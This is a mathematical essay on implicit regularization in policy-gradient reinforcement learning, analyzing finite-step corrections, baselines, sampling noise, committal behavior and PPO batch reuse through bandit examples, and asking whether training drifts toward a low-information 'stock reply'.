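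So far, this matches the effect that the stock reply suggested, but the same expression also has a more ordinary interpretation. Moving the parameters by $-\tfrac h2g_0$ multiplies the probability of each trajectory by about $1-\tfrac h2\,s\cdot g_0$. Adding the distribution part to the policy gradient therefore has the same effect as drawing the data from the policy of half a step ago. That older data contains slightly too few of the trajectories that learning is making more common.

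Ordinary automatic differentiation can miss the distribution part of the second derivatives of $J$. The usual method builds a function from sampled rewards, which are treated as constants, and differentiates it once to get the policy gradient. Differentiating it a second time gives only the frozen-data part. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) showed that this omits terms and built an estimator that tracks how the parameters affect the sampling. *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* (Tang, Kozuno and colleagues, 2021) explains that the problem is specific to RL because supervised learning averages over a fixed distribution, so differentiating the gradient estimate again is enough there.

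The mistake affected MAML in practice, which, like Reptile, trains starting parameters suited to learning new tasks quickly. *ES-MAML* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2019) writes out both parts of the matrix and reports that the original code estimated it incorrectly, so training gave no credit to the behavior that gathers the data for adaptation. Such methods explicitly optimize the reward after an update, so the distribution part enters with a plus sign, the opposite of the implicit term's sign in ordinary training. *MAME* (2019) describes the effect of the distribution part in these methods as raising the likelihood of trajectories that lead to good adaptation steps.

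### A bandit with unequal rewards

The smallest example is a two-armed bandit, a problem with one state and two actions, called arms. The better arm pays 1 and the worse arm pays 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and pulls the better arm with probability

$$p=\text{sigmoid}(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}} .$$

The expected reward is $J=p$, and its first two derivatives are

$$J'=p(1-p),\qquad J''=p(1-p)(1-2p).$$

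The modified flow multiplies the ordinary velocity $J'$ by $1-\tfrac h2J''$. With $h=0.1$, this correction slows learning by 0.48 percent at $p=0.2$, where $J''$ is 0.096, and speeds it up by the same amount at $p=0.8$, where $J''$ is −0.096. The correction is zero at $p=0.5$ and never exceeds 0.49 percent at this step size.

The slowdown is visible in a single step from $p=0.2$, which adds $0.1\times0.16=0.016$ to $\theta$. Gradient flow over the same time adds about 0.016077, because the gradient grows as the policy improves and the flow continuously uses the updated gradient. Above $p=0.5$, the gradient shrinks as the policy improves, so a finite step moves $\theta$ farther than the flow does by using the older, larger gradient throughout.

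Computing the alignment with baseline $b=J$ leads to the same conclusion. At $p=0.2$, the better arm's reward is 0.8 above the baseline and its score is 0.8, so it contributes 0.64 to the update. The worse arm's reward is 0.2 below the baseline and its score is −0.2, so it contributes 0.04. Both contributions increase $\theta$, but the better arm's is 16 times larger, so that arm has the higher alignment and the distribution part makes it less likely. At $p=0.8$ the contributions are swapped. The worse arm, which the policy seldom pulls, then produces the large updates, and making it less likely helps. With this baseline, the correction makes the rarer arm even less likely.

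The slowdown below $p=0.5$ appears in the on-policy version but not when the same policy is trained on labels identifying the better arm. With labels, the objective is $\log p$, whose gradient is $1-p$ and whose second derivative is $-p(1-p)$. The second derivative is negative everywhere, so the finite-step correction speeds up learning at every $p$, by 0.8 percent at both $p=0.2$ and $p=0.8$.

On-policy data has a much larger effect that is already present in gradient flow, the limit of vanishingly small steps. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyzes this limit for a bandit with two contexts, each with its own correct action. If $u$ is the probability of the correct action, the policy gradient contains the factor $u(1-u)$, while the supervised gradient contains only $1-u$. The paper attributes the extra $u$ to the policy generating its own data, because a policy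 that rarely chooses the correct action gets few rewards to learn from.

When the two contexts also share parameters, this factor produces long plateaus. In the experiments, about 20 percent of on-policy runs went through a period when the rate of improvement fell to $10^{-5}$ or less. The plateaus disappeared when the agent chose its actions uniformly at random or learned from labels. These effects can occur even with infinitesimal step sizes, so slow learning in an on-policy run is not evidence of an implicit regularizer. Detecting one requires comparing runs with different step sizes.

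### The baseline decides what counts as the data's share

In the bandit, the distribution part accounts for the entire correction when $b=J$. Another baseline splits the correction differently without changing the training path, so this result does not show that the on-policy regularizer acts entirely through the data.

The reason is that the scores average to zero whatever the parameters are. Differentiating $\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)s(\tau)=0$ gives

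$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla^2\log P_\theta+s\,s^{\mathsf T}\big]=0 .$$

Raising the baseline by $c$ subtracts $c\,\mathbb E[\nabla^2\log P_\theta]$ from the frozen-data part and $c\,\mathbb E[s\,s^{\mathsf T}]$ from the distribution part. These changes cancel. The same holds if the baseline depends on $\theta$, because the baseline's derivative multiplies the average score, which is zero.

In the bandit, the log-probabilities of both arms have the same second derivative, $-p(1-p)$, so the frozen-data part of $J''$ is $p(1-p)(b-p)$. The distribution part is $p(1-p)(1-p-b)$. The table gives both parts for several baselines $b$.

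| Baseline | Frozen, $p=0.2$ | Distribution, $p=0.2$ | Frozen, $p=0.8$ | Distribution, $p=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b=0$ | −0.032 | 0.128 | −0.128 | 0.032 |
| $b=0.5$ | 0.048 | 0.048 | −0.048 | −0.048 |
| $b=J$ | 0 | 0.096 | 0 | −0.096 |
| $b=1$ | 0.128 | −0.032 | 0.032 | −0.128 |
| Sum, any $b$ | 0.096 | | −0.096 | |

At $p=0.2$, the share that comes through the data is 133 percent with no baseline, 50 percent with a baseline of 0.5, and −33 percent with a baseline of 1. At $p=0.8$, the baseline even determines which arm the distribution part makes less likely: the worse arm with $b=J$, but the better arm with $b=0$, because the worse arm then contributes nothing to the update and the better arm has the higher alignment. In the $b=0$ case, the frozen-data part more than offsets this effect, and learning still speeds up by 0.48 percent. The first row also shows how large an error the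 programming mistake described above can cause. At $p=0.2$ with no baseline, differentiating the estimator twice gives −0.032, while the true second derivative is 0.096.

$b=J$ is arguably a good standard choice. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect on exact training, and with $b=J$ it doesn't affect the split either, because $J$ rises by the same constant. With $b=0$, adding the constant would change both parts of the split even though the policy's path stayed the same. The choice of baseline is still a bookkeeping convention, so a claim that some percentage of the regularizer "acts through the data" has no definite meaning without a stated baseline.

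Setting $b=J$ does not always remove the frozen-data part either. *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* (Furmston and Lever, 2015) gives a general condition under which it vanishes. The paper weights each action by its advantage, the amount by which its expected return exceeds the average for that state, which amounts to using a separate baseline for each state. The frozen-data part then vanishes if the second derivative of the log-probability is the same for every action in a state. The short proof in *Convergence Analysis of the Approximate Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) takes that common second derivative outside the sum over actions, leaving the average advantage, which is zero.

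A softmax policy meets the condition if its logits are linear in the parameters. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) models a language model this way by varying only its last-layer weights. The paper's formula for the second derivatives keeps both parts, but the frozen part averages to zero when the advantages are exact, by Furmston and Lever's argument.

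A full network doesn't meet the condition. Suppose a network computes the bandit's log-odds $z$ from many parameters. Then

$$\nabla^2J=J''(z)\,\nabla z\,\nabla z^{\mathsf T}+J'(z)\,\nabla^2z,$$

where the primes are derivatives with respect to $z$. With $b=J$, the first term is the distribution part and the second is the frozen-data part, which reflects the curvature of the network itself. In a deep model the second term could be as large as the first or larger, and it can have either sign.

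### Policies that have almost nothing left to learn from

The penalty in the bandit is proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$. It is largest at $p=0.5$ and zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$, so always pulling the worse arm is penalized no more than always pulling the better one. This is a general feature of softmax policies. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that any nearly deterministic policy has gradients close to zero, whether it is good or bad.

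In the bandit, the implicit term can't hold a policy at the bad end, where the policy rarely produces data that would change it. The modified velocity $J'(1-\tfrac h2J'')$ stays positive unless $h$ exceeds about 21, and even that limit appears only because the expansion stops at the first correction. The exact update $hp(1-p)$ is positive for every step size.

The correction also fades faster than the gradient as $p$ nears 0 or 1. Here $J''=(1-2p)J'$, so $|J''|\le|J'|$ and the correction is at most $\tfrac h2(J')^2$ in size. At $p=0.001$ and $h=0.1$, it slows learning by only 0.005 percent. *Leveraging Non-uniformity in First-order Non-convex Optimization* (Mei, Gao and colleagues, 2021) uses a general bound of this kind for softmax policies, in which the curvature is at most a constant times the norm of the gradient. The correction is therefore small relative to the gradient wherever the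 gradient itself is small.

The bandit is simple enough to add up the delay over a whole run. Gradient flow spends time $d\theta/J'$ on each small stretch $d\theta$, and the correction lengthens that by a factor of about $1+\tfrac h2J''$. The extra time is $\tfrac h2\int (J''/J')\,d\theta$, and since $J''$ is the derivative of $J'$, the integral is a logarithm. Dividing by $h$ turns time into steps:

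$$\text{extra steps}\approx\frac12\ln\frac{J'_{\text{end}}}{J'_{\text{start}}} .$$

The correction, counted in steps, does not depend on the step size. Going from $p=0.2$ to $p=0.5$ at $h=0.1$ takes about 65 steps, of which the correction accounts for 0.22. Between 0.5 and 0.8, it removes the same amount. Starting at $p=0.001$, the policy needs roughly 10,100 steps to reach 0.5, and the correction adds fewer than three. The rest are due to the tiny gradient, which contains the same factor of $p$ that Schaul and colleagues identified.

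Convergence theorems for exact softmax policy gradients also limit what the implicit term could do. If the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every state and the constant step size is small enough, finite updates eventually reach the optimal expected reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. Because these theorems cover finite steps, the implicit term in that setting can change the policy's path and how quickly it converges, but not the expected reward it converges to.

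Convergence can be very slow, though. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes problems with many states in which softmax policy gradients take exponential time or longer to make substantial progress, typically because the optimal action has a probability close to zero. The theorems also don't cover networks that share parameters across states, and assume that episodes can start in any state.

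### When actions lead to other states

The formulas above cover longer episodes if $\tau$ is a whole trajectory. The trajectory's score $s$ is the sum of the scores of its actions, since the environment's probabilities don't depend on $\theta$. The product $s\,s^{\mathsf T}$ then contains products of scores from different times, and these describe how an early action changes the situations in which the policy makes later choices.

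Furmston and Lever write the result state by state. Besides one matrix from products of scores and one from second derivatives of log-probabilities, they get a pair of interaction terms built from

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\text{action}\mid\text{state})\;\nabla Q^{\mathsf T}\big],$$

where $Q$ is the expected return after taking that action in that state. Since the immediate reward doesn't depend on the parameters, $\nabla Q$ comes entirely from the states that follow. *Second-Order Actor-Critic Methods for Discounted MDPs via Policy Hessian Decomposition* (2026) derives the same decomposition. An interaction term is large when an action leads to states where the policy still has a lot to improve.

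The stock-reply example shows what this means for the question of whether training drifts toward behavior that yields little to learn from. Let the model attempt a solution with probability $q$, and let an attempt succeed with probability $c$. One parameter, $\alpha$, is the log-odds of attempting, and another, $\beta$, is the log-odds of success. The stock reply still earns half a point, so

$$J=\frac{1-q}{2}+qc,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial\alpha}=q(1-q)\left(c-\tfrac12\right),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial\beta}=q\,c(1-c).$$

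Start at the tie, with $q=c=\tfrac12$, where the gradient for $\alpha$ is zero. The gradient for $\beta$ is 0.125, because attempts teach the model how to make better attempts. It would be smaller if the model attempted less often, and so would the gradient-norm penalty. The correction therefore pushes toward the stock reply. The mixed second derivative is $q(1-q)c(1-c)=0.0625$, and at $h=0.1$ the push on $\alpha$ is

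$$-\tfrac{0.1}{2}\times0.0625\times0.125\approx-0.00039 .$$

This is a pressure against attempting that exists only because attempts lead to learning. But the parameters never actually move that way.

| Value of $\alpha$ | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact finite updates | 0 | 0.000078 |
| Gradient flow for the same time | 0.000039 | 0.000156 |

The first update improves $\beta$ and leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, so the tie is broken only when the second update begins. Gradient flow responds to the improvement continuously, so it starts moving toward attempting during the first step. The push toward the stock reply measures only how far the finite updates lag behind gradient flow. The modified flow moves toward the stock reply at first, but returns to zero by the end of the first step.

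The same number can describe both a lag and an avoidance of learning because mixed second derivatives are symmetric. The rate at which better attempts raise the gradient for attempting equals the rate at which more attempting raises the gradient for getting better. This symmetry holds because both gradients are derivatives of the same objective $J$, and an update rule that is not the gradient of any function may not have it.

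If the quality of attempts were fixed at one half, $J$ would equal one half for every value of $\alpha$. Its gradient and all its second derivatives would be zero, so exact updates would not change the policy under any baseline. Any drift in that version of the tie must therefore come from the randomness of the samples.

Longer chains of decisions extend the range over which the correction slows learning. Suppose an episode earns a point only if the policy makes $k$ correct choices in a row, each with its own log-odds and the same success probability $p$. The correction slows every parameter by the fraction

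$$\frac h2\,p^k(1-p)\big[k-(k+1)p\big],$$

which for $k=1$ is the bandit result. The slowdown lasts until $p$ reaches $k/(k+1)$. For ten choices, that is about 91 percent per choice, or 39 percent for the whole chain, since each choice that improves raises the gradients for the other nine and the finite step always responds late. Even so, with $h=0.1$ the slowdown for ten choices peaks at only about 0.13 percent, because a long chain seldom earns a reward until most of its choices are already good.

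## What does sampling noise add, and does reusing a batch matter?

When every reply has the same average reward, exact updates don't change the policy, but updates computed from a few sampled replies still do because they are noisy. Some policies produce more of this noise than others, so it could in principle favor the policies that produce the least.

When each update uses new samples, sampling noise adds no average drift to the parameters at order $h^2$ per step, though it does affect how long the policy stays in different regions of parameter space. Making several updates on the same samples can produce such a drift.

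### Noise as diffusion

Li, Tai and E (2017), in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms*, extended the modified flow to noisy gradients. For a policy that climbs $J$, their equation becomes

$$d\theta=\nabla\Big(J-\frac h4\|\nabla J\|^2\Big)dt+\sqrt h\,\Sigma(\theta)^{1/2}\,dW .$$

The first term is the drift, or average motion. The second is the diffusion, a random jitter $dW$ whose variance grows in proportion to time. $\Sigma(\theta)$ is the covariance of the sampled update direction $\hat g$. One step takes time $h$, and the jitter added in that time has covariance $h^2\Sigma$, the same as the actual update $h\hat g$.

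The drift contains only the norm of the full gradient. The per-batch penalty that Smith and colleagues derived for shuffled passes over fixed data is missing, and a two-step calculation shows why. The first update moves the parameters to $\theta+h\hat g_1$. If the policy then collects a new batch, the second update direction averages to the true gradient at the new parameters,

$$\nabla J(\theta+h\hat g_1)\approx\nabla J+h\,\nabla^2J\,\hat g_1 .$$

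The noise in $\hat g_1$ enters linearly here, so averaging over the first batch removes it and leaves $\nabla J+h\,\nabla^2J\,\nabla J$, as with exact gradients. Shuffled passes give a different result because they use each batch exactly once, which makes the batches dependent.

The entropic loss of Ziyin and colleagues corrects the step on each sample separately, so it keeps the per-batch penalty. The stochastic modified equation instead describes the distribution of parameters that SGD produces when it draws new samples at each step.

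Li, Tai and E illustrated the equation with two equally likely losses, $(x-1)^2-1$ and $(x+1)^2-1$, which average to $x^2$. Starting from $x=1$ with $h=0.005$, their formula predicts about 264 steps in which descent dominates, followed by fluctuations around zero with variance $h/(1+h)$. The mean and variance across 5,000 simulated runs agreed well with these predictions. The exact long-run variance of SGD here is $h/(1-h)$, about 1 percent larger than predicted. The noise in this example is equally strong at every $x$, which is not generally true when training a policy.

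### Samples that depend on the policy

Li, Tai and E (2018) make the result rigorous in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, proving that the equation is a second-order weak approximation of SGD. Over a fixed amount of training time (step size times number of steps), the average of any suitably smooth function of the parameters differs between SGD and the equation by at most a constant times $h^2$, though individual runs need not match.

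Their theorem for SGD assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution. On-policy sampling can formally satisfy this if each action is a function of the parameters and a uniform random number $u$, for example by pulling the first arm of a bandit whenever $u<p$. The random numbers then have a fixed distribution even though the actions don't. But the theorem also requires the sampled gradient to change continuously with the parameters for each fixed draw, and here a tiny change in $p$ can switch the arm and make the update jump.

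A more general theorem in the same paper avoids this problem. It requires the mean and second moments of one step to match those of the equation up to errors of order $h^3$, and the third moments to be no larger than that order. The drift and noise strength must also vary smoothly without growing too fast, and the parameters must not take extreme values during the training time considered. The bandits below meet these conditions because their rewards and scores are bounded.

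For a neural network policy, one has to assume these conditions, since scores can grow with the weights, and also that each batch comes from the current parameters. If the method uses a baseline that averages past rewards, or generates replies with an outdated copy of the model, that baseline or copy carries information from one update to the next, so the equation would have to track it alongside $\theta$.

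Two recent papers analyze policy-dependent sampling directly. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) studies a continuous-time approximation of softmax policy gradient on bandits with Gaussian rewards. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) connects such a model to discrete updates in which the current policy samples the arms. The second paper takes a limit in which reward noise grows relative to the average reward, so it supports the general approach but does not give the small-$h$ correction used here.

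### Lingering without a push

Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ has no average drift, and each step changes it by a random amount with variance $h^2D(\theta)$, where $D$ is the noise variance of the update direction. From the middle of a short interval, $\theta$ is equally likely to leave at either end, so it visits neighboring intervals about equally often. Moving a distance $a$ takes about $a^2/(h^2D)$ steps on average, so each visit lasts longer where $D$ is small. Over a long run, the time spent per unit of $\theta$ is therefore proportional to $1/D$.

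The simplest case is a bandit whose two arms both pay 1, trained without a baseline. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of the first arm and $p$ its probability. Pulling the first arm raises $\theta$ by $h(1-p)$, and pulling the second lowers it by $hp$. The average change is zero, and the variance is

$$D=p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

This is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but 0.0099 at $p=0.01$ or $p=0.99$. The policy therefore spends about 25 times as long, per unit of log-odds, near either extreme as in the middle. If $p$ were confined to between 0.01 and 0.99, one of the arms would have a probability above 0.9 about 88 percent of the time, although such policies make up only 52 percent of the range in log-odds.

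The preference for extreme policies came from sampling noise, which an exact baseline removes. With $b=1$, the reward from either arm always equals the baseline, so every update is zero and the policy stays where it started.

The second bandit is the stock-reply problem with a baseline of 0.5 and attempts that always have even odds of success, so only attempts produce updates. Let $p$ be the probability of an attempt. Each attempt changes the log-odds by $\pm0.5h(1-p)$, so

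$$D=0.25\,p(1-p)^2 .$$

| Bandit and baseline | $D$ at $p=0.01$ | $D$ at $p=0.5$ | $D$ at $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms pay 1, no baseline | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Both arms pay 1, baseline 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stock reply or attempt, baseline 0.5 | 0.00245 | 0.03125 | 0.000025 |
| Stock reply or attempt, no baseline | 0.0049 | 0.094 | 0.0025 |

With the baseline of 0.5, the noise is about 100 times smaller at $p=0.99$ than at $p=0.01$. The policy therefore stays longer where it almost always attempts a solution, the opposite of what the original intuition suggested. When the policy rarely attempts, few updates are nonzero, but each of those is large because the score of a rare action is close to 1. As attempts become nearly certain, almost every update is nonzero but tiny, because the score of an attempt is only $1-p$. The noise variance scales with the square of the update's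 size but only linearly with its frequency, so frequent small updates produce less noise than rare large ones.

At $h=0.1$, a random walk with the noise level found at $p=0.5$ takes about 3,200 steps on average to move one unit of log-odds. With the noise level at $p=0.01$ it takes about 41,000 steps, and at $p=0.99$ about 4 million. These times are much longer than the fixed training time for which the approximation theorem gives useful guarantees. But in these two bandits the random walk itself has zero average change at every step, so the argument for the $1/D$ rule doesn't need the theorem.

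Runs can linger near an endpoint without being pushed toward it on average. Of many runs that start at $p=0.5$, half reach 0.99 before 0.01 and half reach 0.01 first, because the average log-odds never changes and both endpoints are equally far from the start in log-odds. The noise level affects only how long runs stay near an endpoint after reaching it.

Even if runs linger much longer at one end, they need not nearly all end up there. If something confined the policy's probability of attempting between 0.01 and 0.99, that probability would be above one half about 98 percent of the time. If the log-odds are unbounded, a rough calculation puts the long-run share at only two thirds. Toward the attempting end, $D$ falls as $e^{-2\theta}$, twice as fast on a logarithmic scale as toward the other end, so runs on that side get about half as far out. The average log-odds has to stay the same, so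 about twice as many runs must be on that side to balance the rest.

A slight difference in reward can cancel the lingering. Suppose attempts succeed with probability $0.5-\delta$, which creates an average push of $-h\delta p(1-p)$ per step. In a confined policy, the time spent per unit of log-odds then changes with $\theta$ at the logarithmic rate

$$(3p-1)-\frac{8\delta}{h(1-p)},$$

where the first part comes from $1/D$ and the second from the push. The second part is larger at every $p$ once $\delta$ exceeds $h/24$. At $h=0.1$ that is about 0.004, so a success rate below roughly 49.6 percent is enough for the policy to spend more time toward the stock reply throughout the range. Averaging $M$ replies per update divides $D$ by $M$, and the required difference shrinks by the same factor.

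The example also shows that small updates do not imply predictable outcomes. At $p=0.99$ the updates are small because the policy almost always chooses to attempt, but each attempt still has a 50% chance of earning nothing.

### How noise can still move behavior

Quantities computed from the parameters can change on average even when the parameters get no average push, because random changes in the parameters shift the average of any curved function of them. In the first bandit, for example, the average change in log-odds is zero at every $p$, but the average change in $p$ is positive when $p$ is below 0.5 and negative when it is above.

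This is also why the two-factor network that Arditi and colleagues studied, which multiplies its input by $u$ and $v$, moves toward equal factors even with new samples at every step. Where $uv=1$, the average update to each factor is zero. But random updates increase each factor's mean square by their variance, and the smaller factor receives the larger updates. The noise also moves the pair off the curve $uv=1$, and the loss gradient then returns it to a slightly more balanced point. The stochastic modified equation has no per-batch penalty in its drift, but diffusion and the loss together can have the same effect as such a penalty.

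A policy can have this structure too. Suppose the log-odds of attempting is $z=uv$, and write $a$ for the sampled reward above baseline times the score with respect to $z$. One update changes $u$ to $u+hav$ and $v$ to $v+hau$, which gives

$$z\;\longrightarrow\;z+ha(u^2+v^2)+h^2a^2z,\qquad u^2-v^2\;\longrightarrow\;(1-h^2a^2)(u^2-v^2).$$

At a tie, $a$ averages to zero and $a^2$ averages to $D$. The log-odds therefore moves away from zero by $h^2Dz$ per step on average, which makes the more likely behavior even more likely. With $u=v=1$, the attempt probability is about 0.73, and at $h=0.1$ the log-odds moves toward attempting by an average of 0.00013 per step. With $u=1$ and $v=-1$, where $z=-1$, it moves toward the stock reply.

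The second formula shows another way to make updates smaller. For a given $z$, unequal factors make $z$ change more with each update, and the noise gradually evens them out. The policy can thus become less sensitive to its training data while still choosing the same replies. A large network can compute the same behavior in many such ways, so shrinking gradients would not show that it samples less informative data.

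### Committing to a poor action

Noise can cause a much more serious problem when one action really is better than the other. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained a policy on a two-armed bandit with rewards 1 and 0, using a baseline of −1. Both rewards exceed this baseline, so pulling either arm makes that arm more likely to be pulled again. If the policy happens to pull the worse arm early on, it can keep pulling that arm and become less and less likely to pull the better one. They call this committal behavior.

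The experiment used natural policy gradient, a variant that adjusts each update for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. In this bandit, that means dividing by the probability of the sampled arm, so the updates don't shrink as the policy becomes nearly certain. At three increasing step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 of 100 runs ended at the worse arm.

The amount of noise alone does not explain such failures. Gradient variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so moving the baseline the same distance above or below its minimum-variance value gives equal variance. Chung and colleagues moved it by 0.5 in each direction in a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. When they lowered it, some of the 15 runs settled on the second-best arm, but when they raised it, all 15 reached the best one. They also prove that in this bandit, the policy can fail permanently with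 the minimum-variance baseline, but reaches the best arm with probability 1 with another baseline that has higher variance.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measure this tendency with a quantity called the committal rate. Suppose the algorithm samples action $a$ at every step forever, and let $\pi_t(a)$ be the resulting probability of $a$ after $t$ steps. The committal rate is

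$$\kappa(a)=\sup\Big\{\alpha\ge0:\ \limsup_{t\to\infty}\,t^\alpha\,[1-\pi_t(a)]<\infty\Big\}.$$

If the total probability of all other actions shrinks like $1/t^\alpha$, the committal rate is $\alpha$. Mei and colleagues prove that an on-policy algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best action only if no worse action has a committal rate above 1.

The threshold comes from the chance of sampling the same action forever. If the remaining probability after $t$ samples is $1/(t+1)$, the chance of $N$ such samples in a row is

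$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac{N}{N+1}=\frac1{N+1},$$

which goes to zero. If the remaining probability is $1/(t+1)^2$ instead, the corresponding product approaches 1/2. Half of all such runs would never try another action.

Plain softmax policy gradient, with positive rewards and no baseline, has a committal rate of exactly 1. Its updates get smaller as the policy becomes more certain, which leaves enough probability for other actions. Natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate, because the probability left for other actions shrinks exponentially. Fast commitment helps with exact gradients, where the updates point the right way, but with sampled actions it creates a positive probability of permanent failure.

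Applied to the stock reply with a baseline of 0.5, the definition gives a committal rate of zero. Sampling this reply any number of times leaves its probability unchanged, so it cannot lock itself in through repetition. A behavior that teaches the model nothing also does nothing to reinforce itself. (A committal rate of zero does not guarantee success, since an algorithm that never changes the policy has one too.)

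The baseline can matter for reasons other than noise reduction. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 if the baseline is the policy's expected reward and the step size is suitably controlled. The variance of the gradient estimates can grow without limit with or without this baseline. The paper attributes the improvement to less aggressive updates, which keep the probability of the best action from falling too far too early.

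Chung and colleagues attribute the failures to the coupling between sampling and updating, since each update changes the data used for the next. They break this coupling by drawing actions from a separate policy that keeps trying every arm, and they weight the samples to correct for the difference between the two policies. Natural policy gradient then converges for any bounded baseline if the smallest sampling probability shrinks more slowly than $t^{-1/2}$.

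These results confirm that a policy can reach a state in which it rarely samples the data that would change it. This happens when a chance sequence of samples reinforces an action and the policy then samples the alternatives less often, which is a different mechanism from an implicit gradient-norm penalty. Plain policy gradient is less prone to permanent failure, but with a negative baseline, Chung and colleagues still found runs that stayed near the worse arm for a long time.

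### When several updates share a batch

Many RL systems update more than once before collecting new data. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, collects a batch with the current policy and makes several passes (epochs) over it in minibatches. The sampled actions and the estimates of how good they were stay fixed during these passes, so the per-batch terms from fixed-data theory apply to the batch until the policy collects a new one.

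The noise averaged out in the earlier calculation because the gradients came from two new batches, whose noise is independent given the parameters. When one batch is used twice, the same noise appears in both gradients, and its product with itself does not average to zero.

The stock-reply bandit shows the result. Suppose the policy samples one reply and updates on it twice, with the baseline still at 0.5. After a successful attempt, the first update makes attempting more likely, which reduces its score, so the second update is slightly smaller. After a failed attempt, the score increases and the second update is slightly larger. Successes and failures are equally common, so on average, failures win by a small margin. The average change in the log-odds of attempting is

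$$-0.25\,h^2p^2(1-p)^2,$$

which is a real push toward the stock reply.

Unlike this plain update, PPO multiplies each gradient by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the policy sampled it, and stops reinforcing an action once this ratio moves too far from 1. When the ratio is near 1 and this limit does not apply, the average change becomes $0.25\,h^2p(1-p)^2(1-2p)$.

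| Change in log-odds of attempting after two updates, $h=0.1$ | $p=0.2$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reply for each update | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same reply twice, no ratio | −0.000064 | −0.000156 | −0.000064 |
| Same reply twice, with ratio | +0.000192 | 0 | −0.000048 |

With the ratio, the push is toward an even mix of the two behaviors, so it favors attempting when attempts are rare. So the direction of the push depends on how the algorithm treats reused data, and there is no general push toward replies that leave the model unchanged.

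In the version without the ratio, the push toward the stock reply comes from continuing to train on old data, not from the implicit gradient-norm term, which cancels half of it. Replacing the two updates with a smooth flow on the same frozen reply for the same total time would give an average change of about −0.000312 at $p=0.5$. The implicit term, which corrects for the finite steps, adds back 0.000156 because the gradient of a sampled attempt shrinks as attempting becomes more likely.

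For $K$ updates on the same batch, the total effect grows in proportion to $K(K-1)/2$ while the steps remain small. At $K=8$, it is 28 times as large as at $K=2$. Averaging over $M$ independent replies divides the effect by $M$.

Rosca and Deisenroth give a more general formula for several SGD steps on known batches. It penalizes the norm of the combined gradient and favors alignment between each batch's current gradient and the starting gradients of the batches before it. Because the formula uses the exact batches and their order instead of averaging over possible samples, it can describe updates that share data.

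### Evidence from PPO's outer loop

The exact coefficients from the bandit calculations don't carry over to PPO, because the calculations use plain SGD and PPO usually runs Adam on minibatches. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) does test the wider claim that sampling noise matters between rounds of data collection. It separates PPO into an inner loop of minibatch updates and an outer loop that collects data and moves from one policy to the next.

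Inner-loop noise is the difference between a minibatch and the full batch, while outer-loop noise is the difference between the full batch and the true objective. Beukman and colleagues treat the size of the policy change per round as the outer step size. They control it with the number of epochs and the strength of a constraint that keeps the new policy near earlier ones.

One study compared RL agents trained to move 512 simulated bodies with gradient descent on a noisy quadratic function of 50 variables. In both cases, performance stopped improving too early when the steps were too large for the noise. The agents' gradients and policy changes stayed large during the plateau, as if the policy were bouncing around a good solution without settling. Strengthening the constraint on a stalled agent let it resume learning and match agents that had trained with the stronger constraint all along.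 Tuning the inner learning rate did not get an agent past the plateau when its outer steps were too large.

Under a weak constraint, more epochs per batch also made a plateau more likely, and a stronger constraint partly prevented this. Weaker constraints worked with larger batches. In Kinetix, a varied set of simulated physics tasks, the researchers increased the number of parallel environments to more than a million, and performance kept improving up to a trillion recorded environment steps.

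If PPO had stalled by settling on behavior that produces small updates, we would expect small gradients at the plateau, but they were large. However, the study did not test whether PPO favors such behavior. Its tasks gave frequent rewards, so an agent usually had some immediate reason to prefer one action to another. Changing the number of epochs also altered both how far the policy moved and how often it reused each sample. Separating those effects would require comparing reused batches with new ones while keeping the total policy change the same.

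## Does the same term appear in fine-tuning on self-generated text?

A language model can also train on its own text without a reward, using the usual log-likelihood loss. Whether the finite-step correction then affects the data depends on which samples the trainer keeps.

If the trainer uses every sample in full, the average update is zero, so there is nothing to correct. If it keeps only the samples that pass a fixed filter, the average update is a policy gradient, so the reinforcement learning results also apply. But if the model writes the prompts and is trained only on the answers, SGD does not generally tend to favor prompts that produce small updates.

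### Training on everything the model writes

Let $P_\theta(x)$ be the probability that the model writes text $x$, and let $s(x)=\nabla\log P_\theta(x)$ be its score. One SGD step with step size $h$ on a fresh sample from the model moves the parameters by $h\,s(x)$. This is REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for every text and no baseline. Scores average to zero over the model's own samples, so the average update direction $G(\theta)$ is zero at every $\theta$. The finite-step correction $-\tfrac h2G'G$, where $G'$ is the matrix of derivatives of $G$, is therefore also zero.

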